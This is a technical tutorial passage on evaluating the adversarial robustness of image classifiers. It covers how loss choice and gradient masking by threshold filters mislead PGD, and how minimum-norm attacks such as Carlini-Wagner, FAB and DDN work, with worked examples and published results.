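−(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i, summed over the wrong labels i

As in the two-class case, this gradient is close to zero when the classifier is very confident of the correct label. Normalising it would restore its length in exact arithmetic, but computers usually store these numbers in single precision, with about seven significant digits.

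Suppose the correct label's score exceeds the only serious rival's by 30. Single precision rounds p_y to exactly 1, so the first term disappears and the attack no longer pushes the correct label's score down. The rival's probability is about 10⁻¹³. If the gradient of the rival's score has length 10, the remaining gradient has length 10⁻¹², which is so short that the L2 attack takes only about 1% of a full step. A sign step would still change pixels by the full amount. With a score gap of a little over 100, the computed gradient is exactly zero and neither attack changes the image.

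A defence can cause this without becoming any more robust. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but makes the classifier look far more certain. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero at almost every pixel value. PGD was ineffective against the original network, but dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. In their larger L-infinity comparison, the network's robust accuracy was 78.94% under each of the six fixed-step attacks and Auto-PGD when they used cross-entropy, but between 40% and 43% when they used a loss based directly on the scores.

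### What the other losses change

The margin loss, max z_i − z_y, is the highest rival's score minus the correct label's. Its gradient contains no probabilities, so it doesn't fade as the classifier becomes more certain. Its value still depends on the scale of the scores, however, and extreme rescaling could cause numerical trouble again. To avoid this, Croce and Hein divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. They call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR), "logit" being another word for a score:

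DLR = (max z_i − z_y) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Suppose the correct label scores 10 and the next two labels score 8 and 5. The margin is −2 and the DLR is −2/5, or −0.4. If all the scores are ten times larger, the margin becomes −20 but the DLR is still −0.4. Like the margin, the DLR is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

With a normalised step, what matters is how a loss weighs the gradients of the different scores. For the scores of 10, 8 and 5, the weights are:

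| Loss | Correct label | Highest rival | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.124 | +0.118 | +0.006 |
| Margin | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.12 | +0.20 | −0.08 |

After normalisation, cross-entropy and the margin loss give almost the same step here, because only one rival label has much probability. DLR also pushes down the third label's score. Cross-entropy differs more from the margin loss when several rival labels have similar scores, because it then pushes all of those scores up at once.

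An attack can reach a high loss without changing the classifier's decision. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real network at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. One perturbed image had a cross-entropy of 1.196, but the classifier still gave the correct label a probability of 30% and the next most likely label 20%. Another perturbation of the same image had a lower cross-entropy, 1.057, but succeeded because the classifier gave the correct label 35% and a wrong label 57%.

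Their attack works in stages, first minimising the correct label's probability, p_y, and then raising the probability of the most likely wrong label. They report that it beats earlier attacks with less computation. The improvement must come from the later stages, because the gradient of −p_y is p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy, so both losses give the same sign step and, apart from rounding, the same normalised step.

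Sriramanan and colleagues change the early part of the attack instead. They add a term to a margin computed from probabilities. The term rewards any change in the classifier's output, and they gradually reduce it to zero. They do this to smooth the loss at first, so that the attack is less likely to start in a poor direction. The term's gradient is zero at the original image, where the output has not changed yet, so this attack needs a random start.

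In L-infinity, the choice of loss can decide the outcome of an evaluation. On the L2-trained networks that Croce and Hein tested, it made little difference. These are the robust accuracies they measured with Auto-PGD:

| L2-trained network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | DLR with nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, network 1 | 74.65% | 74.49% | 74.94% | 72.91% |
| CIFAR-10, network 2 | 69.60% | 70.06% | 70.20% | 69.24% |
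| CIFAR-10, network 3 | 68.53% | 68.71% | 68.95% | 67.68% |
| CIFAR-10, network 4 | 66.57% | 66.99% | 67.02% | 66.44% |
| CIFAR-10, network 5 | 66.19% | 66.54% | 66.53% | 66.09% |
| ImageNet | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.9% | 28.3% |

The three untargeted losses give accuracies within 0.8 points of one another on every network, and plain cross-entropy is the best of them on four of the six. The last column comes from separate runs that use a targeted version of DLR to aim at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn. These runs lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.4 points more than the best untargeted loss. They used 900 steps per image instead of 500, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation, but trying different targets seems more useful than switching between untargeted losses.

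All six networks were trained against L2 attacks, and none showed signs of gradient masking. The results therefore provide little evidence about networks trained against L-infinity attacks. PGD greatly overestimated the L2 robustness of one such network, Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST classifier.

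## Why a correctly converted attack can still miss most L2 adversarial examples

Tramèr and Boneh ran a PGD attack with no obvious faults on that classifier. It took 100 steps from each of 40 starting points, but succeeded on at most a quarter of the images that had adversarial examples within the L2 radius. It missed the others because the network's gradients carried almost no information about most of the image.

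### The conjecture about first-order attacks

A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find much higher losses than PGD. Besides the 100,000 restarts, their evidence was that the local maxima had nearly the same loss, even though they lay about as far apart as random points in the L-infinity cube and the perturbations leading to them were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

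From this they concluded that a network that resists PGD would resist a wide range of attacks that "encompasses all current approaches". They compared this with cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with a realistic amount of computing time.

The evidence was narrower than the conclusion, because every run used the L-infinity norm and started inside the L-infinity cube. The conjecture also covers only gradient-based attacks, so an attack that works from the network's decisions can outperform PGD by any margin without contradicting it. Some adversarial perturbations in the paper pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and larger perturbations aligned less well with the gradient, which hinted at trouble as perturbations grow.

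### How the claim about L2 robustness changed

The early version of the paper also tested the L-infinity-trained MNIST network with L2 PGD. It reported that the network "retains significant resistance" to L2 perturbations, with quite good accuracy even at a radius of 4.5. It added that perturbations this large could confuse a person.

That remark should have raised doubts about the result. An L2 ball of radius 3.96 can contain both a real 3 and a real 7, so a classifier that gave the same prediction throughout a ball of radius 4.5 would sometimes be wrong. Very high robust accuracy at such a radius is more likely to mean that the attack failed.

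In the final version, Mądry and colleagues keep the measurement but reverse the interpretation. They write that PGD finds no adversarial examples even at 4.5, but that the network is unlikely to be that robust because perturbations of that size would change the digit itself. They cite later work that found PGD overestimates the network's L2 robustness. They also ran 2,000 steps of the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions, and found the network much easier to fool. In their closing claim, they now describe the MNIST networks as robust to a wide range of powerful L-infinity adversaries, where the early version did not limit the claim to L-infinity.

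The L2 attack described in the final version takes normalised steps long enough to cross the ball, so settings copied from the L-infinity attack can't explain the mistake.

### What other attacks found at the same radius

Tramèr and Boneh trained several MNIST networks with the same architecture and attacked each on 1,000 test images. For L2, they set the radius to 2 and ran three attacks: PGD, the Boundary Attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for the shortest successful perturbation. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if all three attacks failed on it.

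| Network trained against | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary Attack | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11.0% | 10.4% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| L-infinity | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| L2 | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

On the ordinary and L2-trained networks, the gradient attacks do better than the Boundary Attack, as expected, because they have more information. On the L-infinity-trained network, the Boundary Attack does better by 64 percentage points, and the two gradient attacks differ by only three images in 1,000. An evaluator who ran both gradient attacks and took their agreement as confirmation would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least 67 points.

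At an L-infinity radius of 0.3, however, PGD was the stronger attack on the same network. Robust accuracy was 91.1% under PGD and 98.5% under a later, gradient-free version of the Boundary Attack.

Croce and colleagues used 500 test images to compare their own attack with PGD and Carlini-Wagner on one of the networks that Mądry and colleagues had released. Croce and colleagues' attack searches one linear region of the network after another for the shortest successful perturbation. PGD took 40 steps of ε/4 from either one or 10,000 starting points, and Carlini-Wagner ran for up to 100,000 iterations.

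| L2 radius | PGD, one run | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini-Wagner | Linear-region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 0.0% |

The network classified 492 of the 500 images correctly before any attack. At radius 2, the linear-region search found adversarial examples for 476 of them. A single PGD run succeeded on 86 images, or 18% as many, and 10,000 restarts succeeded on 224, or 47% as many. Those restarts took 400,000 gradient computations per image.

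The linear-region search finds an adversarial example within a distance of about 1.25 for half of the test images. With a single PGD run, measured robust accuracy is still well above 50% at a radius of 3.

These results also show that different starting points do not all lead to similar losses in L2, which counts against one part of the conjecture's evidence. In L-infinity, going from one run to 20 changed this kind of network's robust accuracy by less than three points. In L2, 10,000 restarts lowered it by 28 points at radius 2 and by 59 at radius 3.

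Schott and colleagues had found the weakness earlier. Croce and colleagues report that Schott's team attacked the same network with 11 methods of various kinds, kept the best result for each image, and reduced robust accuracy to 35% at radius 1.5. The linear-region search alone reduced it to 25.8%.

Mądry and colleagues maintain in the final version of their paper that L-infinity training still makes the network more robust to L2 attacks than ordinary training does. This holds at small radii. Under the best attack in each case, the L-infinity-trained network that Croce and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 73.6% at radius 1, compared with 47.2% for an ordinarily trained network. At radius 2, the advantage almost disappeared, with accuracies of 3.2% and 0.2%.

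### Filters with no gradient on dark pixels

Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of their L-infinity-trained networks. The first layer has 32 filters, each of which normally combines a pixel with its neighbours. After training, the networks used only three of them, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter takes one pixel, scales it, subtracts a constant and applies a ReLU. For a pixel of brightness x, its output is

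ReLU(a·(x − t))

where t is a threshold and a is the slope above it. In the network from the table above, Tramèr and Boneh found two filters with a threshold of about 0.3, whose slopes were 0.6 and 1.34, and one with a threshold of about 0.7 and a slope of 0.86. All three outputs are zero for any pixel at or below 0.3, and below 0.3 their gradients are zero as well.

Most of an MNIST image is black background, so most of its pixels start in that flat range. Brightening one of them slightly has no effect on the three filters, so the gradient doesn't indicate which background pixels would change the decision if they became bright enough. The gradient at these pixels isn't exactly zero, because the other filters keep very small weights, but it comes only from those weak filters and may be unrelated to the strong ones.

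Normalising the gradient doesn't help, because the problem is its direction. Suppose an image has 100 stroke pixels with a gradient of 1 each and 630 black pixels with a gradient of 0.001 each. A normalised step of length 2 changes each stroke pixel by 0.2 and each black pixel by 0.0002. PGD uses nearly all of its budget changing the brightness of the existing stroke, although adding a new stroke might be much more effective.

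The L2 budget is large enough to add one. Spread over all 784 pixels, a budget of 2 changes each by 0.071, far below the threshold. Concentrated, it can bring 44 black pixels up to 0.3, since 44 × 0.3² is just under 4. At exactly 0.3 the filters still give nothing, so a good attack uses fewer pixels and goes further. For a simple filter ReLU(x − 0.3), the possibilities look like this:

| Black pixels changed | Brightness of each | Total filter output |
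|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.071 | 0 |
| 44 | 0.302 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 0.603 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.8 |

With k pixels, the total output is 2√k − 0.3k, which is greatest when k is about 11 and each pixel reaches twice the threshold. That is enough for a faint line 11 pixels long. If a gradient attack starts from black pixels, the gradient doesn't indicate that drawing this line would increase the output, or where to put it.

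Tramèr and Boneh tested this explanation by plotting the loss for one image at combinations of two perturbations, one from PGD and one from the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack's perturbation, which succeeded, was at right angles to the direction PGD had explored, and the loss rose in sharp steps. On the flat part of a step, the gradient does not show that the loss rises further on.

The thresholds may also partly explain why robust accuracy under 10,000 restarts fell from 53.6% at radius 2 to 6.4% at radius 3. At radius 2, random starting noise has a standard deviation of about 0.071 per pixel, so a black pixel must rise 4.2 standard deviations to pass the 0.3 threshold. Only about one start in 120 lifts any of the 630 black pixels that far. At radius 3, the average start lifts 1.6 of them over the threshold, which gives PGD a useful gradient on those pixels from the beginning.

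This can't be the full explanation, though. At radius 1.5, the chance that any of 10,000 starts lifts a black pixel past 0.3 is only about 7%, but the restarts lowered accuracy by 14 points. Grey pixels at the edges of strokes, which start closer to the threshold, may account for some of that drop.

### Why L-infinity attacks at 0.3 are not misled

An L-infinity attacker with a radius of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most. All three filters output zero up to that value, so the zero gradient is correct. No allowed change to that pixel would affect the filters, so the threshold is a real defence here, even against gradient-free attacks.

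The gradient is also accurate for white pixels, which the attacker can lower from 1 to 0.7. Over that range, the first two filters stay active and the third reaches zero only at the very end. The loss is rather flat, so the gradient is small, but it has no steps that the gradient misses inside the L-infinity cube, as Tramèr and Boneh point out. Starting PGD from 100,000 points in the cube could not have revealed the problem, because every one of those points lies below the threshold for a black pixel.

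The match between the thresholds and the training radius is probably not a coincidence. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's accuracy under L-infinity PGD drops sharply once the radius slightly exceeds 0.3, and they suggest that training tuned the thresholds to exactly that value.

PGD can find this weakness in L-infinity, even though it misses the similar one in L2, partly because of where it starts. At an L-infinity radius of 0.35, a random start puts about 45 of the 630 black pixels (7%) above 0.3, and the attack then has a useful gradient on all of them. A sign step also moves a pixel by the full amount, however weak its gradient is. That is wasteful under an L2 budget, but it helps against this network because it can push other black pixels over the threshold, though not always in a useful place.

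The thresholding filters explain well what L2 PGD misses, but they don't make a network robust on their own, even in L-infinity. Mądry and colleagues tried building the same features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled those networks on every test image. The adversarially trained networks also had unusually sparse weights in the second layer and strong biases for and against particular digits in the last one, and their L-infinity robustness depends on these layers too.

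### Are the gradients simply too small?

Tramèr and Boneh discuss a different explanation by Li and colleagues, who proposed that gradient attacks make little progress because the L-infinity-trained network has much smaller gradients than an ordinary network.

Normalising an L2 step removes the effect of the gradient's length unless that length is close to zero, as it can be under cross-entropy when the network is very confident. Near-zero gradients don't seem to be the main cause here, because Carlini-Wagner uses a loss based directly on the scores, which should avoid most of the problem, and it still left robust accuracy at 78.4% in one experiment and 64.4% in the other. Slow progress doesn't seem to be the obstacle either, since raising the attack's limit from 10,000 iterations to 100,000 in the second experiment broke only four more images out of 500.

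Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients don't explain why PGD appears to work so well on the same network in L-infinity. On its own, this objection is weaker than it looks, because a sign step also discards the gradient's length and so would handle small gradients better than a raw L2 step would. But together with the Carlini-Wagner results and the plotted steps in the loss, it makes a strong case for thresholds as the cause. The gradients probably are small, partly because of the thresholds, but the attack misses examples because the gradients lack information about background pixels.

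### Networks trained against L2 attacks

The gap almost disappears when the network is trained on L2 PGD. For the L2-trained MNIST network of Croce and colleagues, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the linear-region search all gave a robust accuracy between 67% and 71% at radius 2. At radius 3, a single PGD run found fewer adversarial examples than the linear-region search, giving a robust accuracy of 19.2% against 11.2%, but 10,000 restarts lowered the PGD figure to 9.6%.

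Tramèr and Boneh find this surprising, with good reason. Their L-infinity-trained network scored 78.1% under L2 PGD, while the network trained on exactly that attack scored 74.7%. The L2 network would therefore have scored better on its own training objective if it had learned the thresholds and hidden its gradients. Training instead produced a network that did slightly worse on that objective but was far more robust to other attacks. Nothing in the training method guarantees this outcome, so L2 training is evidence against gradient masking but doesn't rule it out.

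### Smaller gaps on traffic signs and photographs

MNIST is an extreme case because most of its pixels are black or white, which makes thresholding an easy defence. Croce and colleagues ran the same comparison on German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, again with 500 images each. The table gives results at the largest radius they tested for each network, where the attacks tend to differ most.

| Network | L2 radius | PGD, one run | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini-Wagner | Linear-region search |
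|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, ordinary | 0.8 | 26.8% | 23.4% | 12.4% | 10.8% |
| Signs, L2-trained | 0.8 | 22.2% | 21.8% | 22.2% | 21.2% |
| Signs, L-infinity-trained | 1.25 | 16.4% | 13.0% | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.4 | 18.2% | 14.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained | 1.25 | 33.6% | 30.2% | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained | 1.25 | 34.8% | 32.4% | 12.0% | 13.0% |

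PGD overestimates robustness on most of these networks, but the pattern differs from the one on MNIST. On traffic signs, the ordinary network has the largest gap. On CIFAR-10, the L2-trained and L-infinity-trained networks have almost identical gaps, and Carlini-Wagner closes both. Since Carlini-Wagner is also a gradient attack, those networks' gradients must contain enough information to find the adversarial examples. The more likely cause of the gaps is some feature of the PGD attack.

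On the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy under a single PGD run was 39.0% at radius 0.75, 35.2% at 1.0 and 34.8% at 1.25, while under Carlini-Wagner it fell from 33.2% to 12.0% over the same range. PGD fails on about a third of the images even as its budget grows. If the attack used cross-entropy, as PGD usually does, its gradients may have vanished on images that the network classified with great confidence. Steps of ε/4 also get longer as the radius grows, and might overshoot. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

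The problem is minor at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, where Carlini-Wagner and both versions of PGD agree to within 1.4 points on the L2-trained network and 0.4 points on the L-infinity-trained one. The radius of 1.25 is about four times the L2 training radius of 80/255, so few people would rely on a robustness claim at that radius.

A much larger CIFAR-10 network, which Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity attacks, showed little sign of a gap between PGD and the linear-region search, even at 1.25. On 100 images, PGD with 1,000 restarts gave 15% and the linear-region search gave 12%. So L-infinity training doesn't always produce a network whose robustness L2 PGD badly overestimates.

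Croce and colleagues also tested two MNIST networks trained to be provably robust at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. The first network's training also included adversarial training with PGD. At an L2 radius of 2, the results were:

| Network | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini-Wagner | Linear-region search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27.0% | 41.2% | 4.8% |
| Second | 17.6% | 66.2% | 14.8% |

On the second network, PGD came close to the linear-region search, while Carlini-Wagner was off by more than 50 points. On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner did well and PGD failed. The paper doesn't examine the filters of these two networks, so thresholds are a plausible but unestablished explanation for the results on the second network.

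### How training on several norms can hide gradients

Someone who wants a network to resist L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks might simply train it on all three. Tramèr and Boneh tried this on MNIST in two ways. The "avg" strategy trains on the perturbations from all three attacks, and the "max" strategy trains only on whichever perturbation gives the highest loss for each image. At an L2 radius of 2, the networks scored as follows:

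| Training strategy | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary Attack | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg | 77.7% | 72.3% | 64.6% | 58.3% |
| Max | 75.7% | 71.8% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

Both networks look more robust under L2 PGD than the network trained on L2 alone, which scored 74.7%. But they are 14 to 16 percentage points less robust than that network under all the attacks combined.

They had learned threshold filters too. Thresholds do defend against the L-infinity attack, so training favours them. But they also remove the gradients on dark pixels, so the L1 and L2 attacks used in training stop finding adversarial examples. The training loss then falls for all three norms, although the network has become robust only in L-infinity.

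The max strategy, which trains the network on the perturbation with the highest loss, can reinforce this. If the L2 attack fails on a training image because the gradients give it no direction, its perturbation has a low loss, so the network trains on the L-infinity perturbation instead. The more completely the thresholds hide the L2 adversarial examples, the less often the network trains on L2 perturbations.

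Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending certified defences to several norms, but both are expensive. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, kept to gradients and changed how the attacks combine. Their method, multi steepest descent, runs a single attack instead of three. At each step it does the following:

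1. From the current perturbation, it takes one steepest-ascent step for each norm.
2. It projects each result onto the ball for its own norm.
3. It keeps the result with the highest loss and continues from there.

The L-infinity, L2 and L1 steps therefore compete throughout the attack, whereas the max strategy compares only the finished perturbations. On MNIST, with radii of 0.3, 2 and 10 for L-infinity, L2 and L1, the three strategies gave these robust accuracies:

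| Training strategy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Max | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| Multi steepest descent | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

Maini and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with a broad set of methods, including the Boundary Attack, and ran most of the methods with 10 restarts. The L2 result for multi steepest descent is close to the 69.2% result for a network they trained on L2 alone.

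They also examined the first-layer filters. The avg and max networks had filters like those of an L-infinity-trained network, while the network trained with multi steepest descent had fewer threshold filters. Networks with more threshold filters were more vulnerable to gradient-free L1 and L2 attacks. This is a correlation among a handful of networks, but it supports the explanation that Tramèr and Boneh reached by looking at individual networks.

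Maini and colleagues found that if multi steepest descent leaves the network too weak against one type of perturbation, changing the step size for that norm relative to the others can correct the imbalance. This didn't help the avg and max strategies. A likely reason is that a longer step immediately raises the loss more, so multi steepest descent selects that type of perturbation more often and the network trains on it more. In the other two strategies, each attack runs to the end separately, and its step size has much less effect on its final loss. Changing the step size also can't restore a gradient that the filters have removed.

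To get reasonable results from the older avg and max strategies on MNIST, Maini and colleagues had to strengthen the L1 attack in other ways, enlarging its radius from 10 to 12 for avg and adding restarts for max. Even so, only 10% of the settings they tried for max led to a robust accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of those for multi steepest descent led to more than 50%. Nearly all the networks scored above 50% when evaluated only with gradient attacks, and a single gradient-free L1 attack caused most of the drop. Anyone choosing settings by PGD accuracy alone would therefore have had little basis for telling the good networks from the bad ones.

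Gradient masking also occurred in a CIFAR-10 network that Maini and colleagues trained only on L1 PGD. The network resisted that attack reasonably well, but its robust accuracy fell to 7.9% once they added gradient-free attacks. Tramèr and Boneh had a related problem when training with SLIDE, their L1 attack. When the attack changed a fixed share of the pixels at every step, the network learned to resist that particular attack and little else. They solved this by drawing the share at random for each attack, between 0.5% and 20% of the values. Their L1-trained CIFAR-10 network then kept 66.6% accuracy under SLIDE and 66.2% under all their L1 attacks combined, although at a radius of 7.8 instead of 12.

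## Attacks built to minimise the L2 distance

A minimum-norm attack can leave the ball that PGD searches, find an adversarial example farther out and then work back towards the original image. This helps on classifiers like the L-infinity-trained MNIST network with its threshold filters. A single run also covers every radius, which saves computation when evaluating more than one.

### Converting between distances and robust accuracy

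A minimum-norm attack returns the length of the shortest successful perturbation it found for each image. This distance is 0 if the classifier already gets the image wrong, and infinite if the attack fails. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε.

If five images have distances of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and infinity, robust accuracy is 60% at radius 0.5 and 40% at radius 0.8. Plotting robust accuracy at every radius gives a curve. Each point on the curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, just as each distance is an upper bound on the true minimum distance.

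An evaluator can also estimate the minimum distance with a fixed-budget attack by running it at a series of radii. Cinà and colleagues do this in AttackBench, their comparison of gradient attacks. For L2, they start at radius 1, halve it after a success and double it after a failure. Once they have both a success and a failure, they bisect the interval between them until they have used ten runs in all. For an image with a minimum distance of 0.7, the attack should succeed at 1 and fail at 0.5, and the eight remaining runs narrow the interval to about 0.002.

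The search can still go wrong if the run at 0.75 misses the adversarial example, because it then continues between 0.75 and 1 and never goes back below 0.75. The computation that a minimum-norm attack would use for one run is also split across ten.

In *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack*, Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2019) report that PGD is usually faster than the Carlini-Wagner attack but needs larger perturbations when both use the same settings for every image. They also report that the two attacks become similar when the settings are tuned to each image.

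### Carlini-Wagner: a penalty in place of a radius

Carlini and Wagner developed their attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) to test defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. That defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image.

Their L2 attack has no radius. It minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a penalty for leaving the decision unchanged:

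minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(s_correct − s_rival, 0)

Here x′ is the perturbed image, s_correct is the correct label's score and s_rival is the highest score among the other labels. A larger weight c puts more emphasis on causing a wrong answer and less on keeping the perturbation short.

A classifier with two pixels makes the role of c clear. Suppose the correct label leads its only rival by

10 · (0.3 − 0.6δ₁ − 0.8δ₂)

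The shortest path to the boundary runs along (0.6, 0.8) and has length 0.3. For a given c, the objective is smallest at a distance of 5c from the input in that direction, or on the boundary if 5c is more than 0.3. With c = 0.03, the attack stops halfway, at 0.15, and the input is still classified correctly. The attack reaches the boundary only if c is at least 0.06. For any linear classifier, this threshold is 2d\*/G, where d\* is the distance to the boundary and G is the length of the gradient of the lead.

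The right c therefore depends on the distance, which the attacker doesn't know, and the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 lowers the right c from 0.06 to 0.0006. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) plotted the best c for MNIST images, which ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536.

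The attack finds c by binary search and repeats the whole minimisation for each value it tries. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a library of attacks, gives the goal as the smallest c whose minimiser fools the classifier. If c is much too large, a short run can easily end with a perturbation that is too long. With c = 1 in the two-pixel example, the penalty pushes the image outward with a force of 10 until it crosses the boundary, and then the distance term pulls it back with a force of only about 0.6.

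The attack keeps pixels in range by writing each as

x′ = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2

and changing w, which can take any value. This removes the need for clipping, but it makes completely black pixels awkward, since they correspond to w = −∞. If an implementation starts them at a brightness of one millionth instead, w is −6.9, and it has to rise to −0.4 to reach a brightness of 0.3. The attack usually takes its steps with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each variable according to its recent gradients. With a step size of 0.01, Adam would need about 650 steps for that change, so a short run may hardly touch a dark background.

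*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes the attack as powerful but often much slower than others, and suggests keeping c fixed to save time. Even long runs can fail, as they did on the L-infinity-trained MNIST network.

### The augmented Lagrangian attack: adjusting the penalty during the run

The augmented Lagrangian attack, known as ALMA, also puts a price on leaving the decision unchanged, but it adjusts the price as it goes instead of restarting for each new value. In the textbook form of the method, the weight μ changes according to

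μ ← max(0, μ + ρ · (s_correct − s_rival))

where ρ sets how fast it adapts. While the classifier is right, the lead is positive and the weight rises. Once the classifier is wrong, the weight falls and the distance term can shorten the perturbation.

In the two-pixel example with ρ = 0.02, if the method fully minimises its objective between updates, the weight goes from 0 to 0.03, 0.045 and 0.0525. Each update halves the gap to 0.06, the value that Carlini-Wagner has to find by binary search. A real attack updates the weight while the image is still changing, so the weight can rise or fall too quickly, especially if the scores jump or the gradient points the wrong way.

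### DeepFool and FAB: stepping to an estimated boundary

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, needs no radius, step size or penalty. At the current image it treats every score as a linear function, which gives an estimated distance to the boundary with each wrong label i:

distance ≈ (s_correct − s_i) / ‖∇s_correct − ∇s_i‖₂

DeepFool steps slightly past the nearest estimated boundary and repeats until the label changes. The nearest boundary does not always belong to the label with the second-highest score. Suppose the current label, "7", scores 10, while "1" scores 8 and "9" scores 7, so the gaps are 2 and 3. If the corresponding gradient differences have lengths 2 and 6, dividing the gaps by these lengths gives estimated distances of 1.0 and 0.5, so DeepFool steps towards the boundary with "9".

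DeepFool is fast because it stops at the first success, but it has no step that moves back towards the original image. Suppose an earlier step has left the two-pixel perturbation at (0.4, 0). DeepFool then moves straight to the boundary, 0.06 away, at (0.436, 0.048). This perturbation has length 0.439, although 0.3 would have been enough.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed their attack, FAB, to correct this. It estimates the boundary as DeepFool does, then finds two points on it: the one nearest to the current image and the one nearest to the original. Both are exact projections that respect the pixel range, whereas DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards. FAB moves to a weighted average of the two points, where the original's share is

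min(a / (a + b), a_max)

Here a and b are the distances from the current image and the original to the estimated boundary. When the current image is near the boundary, a is small and FAB relies mostly on that image, because the linear estimate is most accurate near the point where it was computed.

In the two-pixel example, a is 0.06 and b is 0.3. With a_max set to 0.1, the average is (0.410, 0.067), which has length 0.416. FAB steps slightly past this point to help cross the boundary. Whenever the image is misclassified, the attack keeps 90% of the perturbation and continues from there, so it follows the boundary while moving closer to the original. At the end, FAB interpolates between the original and the best adversarial example three times to remove any excess perturbation.

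Multiplying the scores by a constant multiplies the gap and the gradient equally, so it doesn't affect FAB's output. This protects FAB from the vanishing gradients that can stop cross-entropy attacks. But FAB needs a gradient for every label, which makes each query slower. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) reports that one FAB query on a CIFAR-10 network took about 84 milliseconds, compared with 24 to 27 for other L2 attacks. The difference would be larger with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. FAB also takes both the direction and the length of its steps from the gradient, so a misleading gradient can move it far in the wrong direction.

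### DDN: a radius that grows and shrinks

Rony and colleagues' attack, Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), is the closest of these methods to PGD. It takes the same normalised step, but changes the radius every time:

```
z = x; radius = 1
repeat for the chosen number of steps:
    g = gradient of the cross-entropy at z
    if the classifier is wrong at z: radius = 0.95 * radius
    else: radius = 1.05 * radius
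    d = (z - x) + alpha * g / norm2(g)
    z = clip(x + radius * d / norm2(d), 0, 1)
return the closest misclassified z
```

DDN always scales the perturbation to the current radius, lengthening it if necessary, whereas PGD only shortens perturbations that are too long. The step size `alpha` follows a cosine curve from 1 down to 0.01 over the run.

This example runs DDN on the two-pixel classifier, which is wrong when 0.6δ₁ + 0.8δ₂ exceeds 0.3. The first step from the original image would already point the right way, so the example starts from the perturbation δ = (0.4, 0), with a radius of 0.4, to show the direction changing. The steps have a fixed length of 0.2, and the radius changes by 20% instead of 5%. The original image is at (0.4, 0.4), which leaves enough room for every step to avoid clipping.

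| Step | Radius | Perturbation | 0.6δ₁ + 0.8δ₂ | Classifier | Angle from best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | (0.400, 0) | 0.240 | Right | 53° |
| 1 | 0.480 | (0.459, 0.141) | 0.388 | Wrong | 36° |
| 2 | 0.384 | (0.341, 0.177) | 0.346 | Wrong | 26° |
| 3 | 0.307 | (0.248, 0.181) | 0.294 | Right | 17° |
| 4 | 0.369 | (0.270, 0.251) | 0.363 | Wrong | 10° |

In step 1, for example, the classifier was correct at the start, so the radius grows from 0.4 to 0.48. Adding 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the perturbation gives (0.52, 0.16), which has length 0.544. Scaling this vector to length 0.48 gives (0.459, 0.141).

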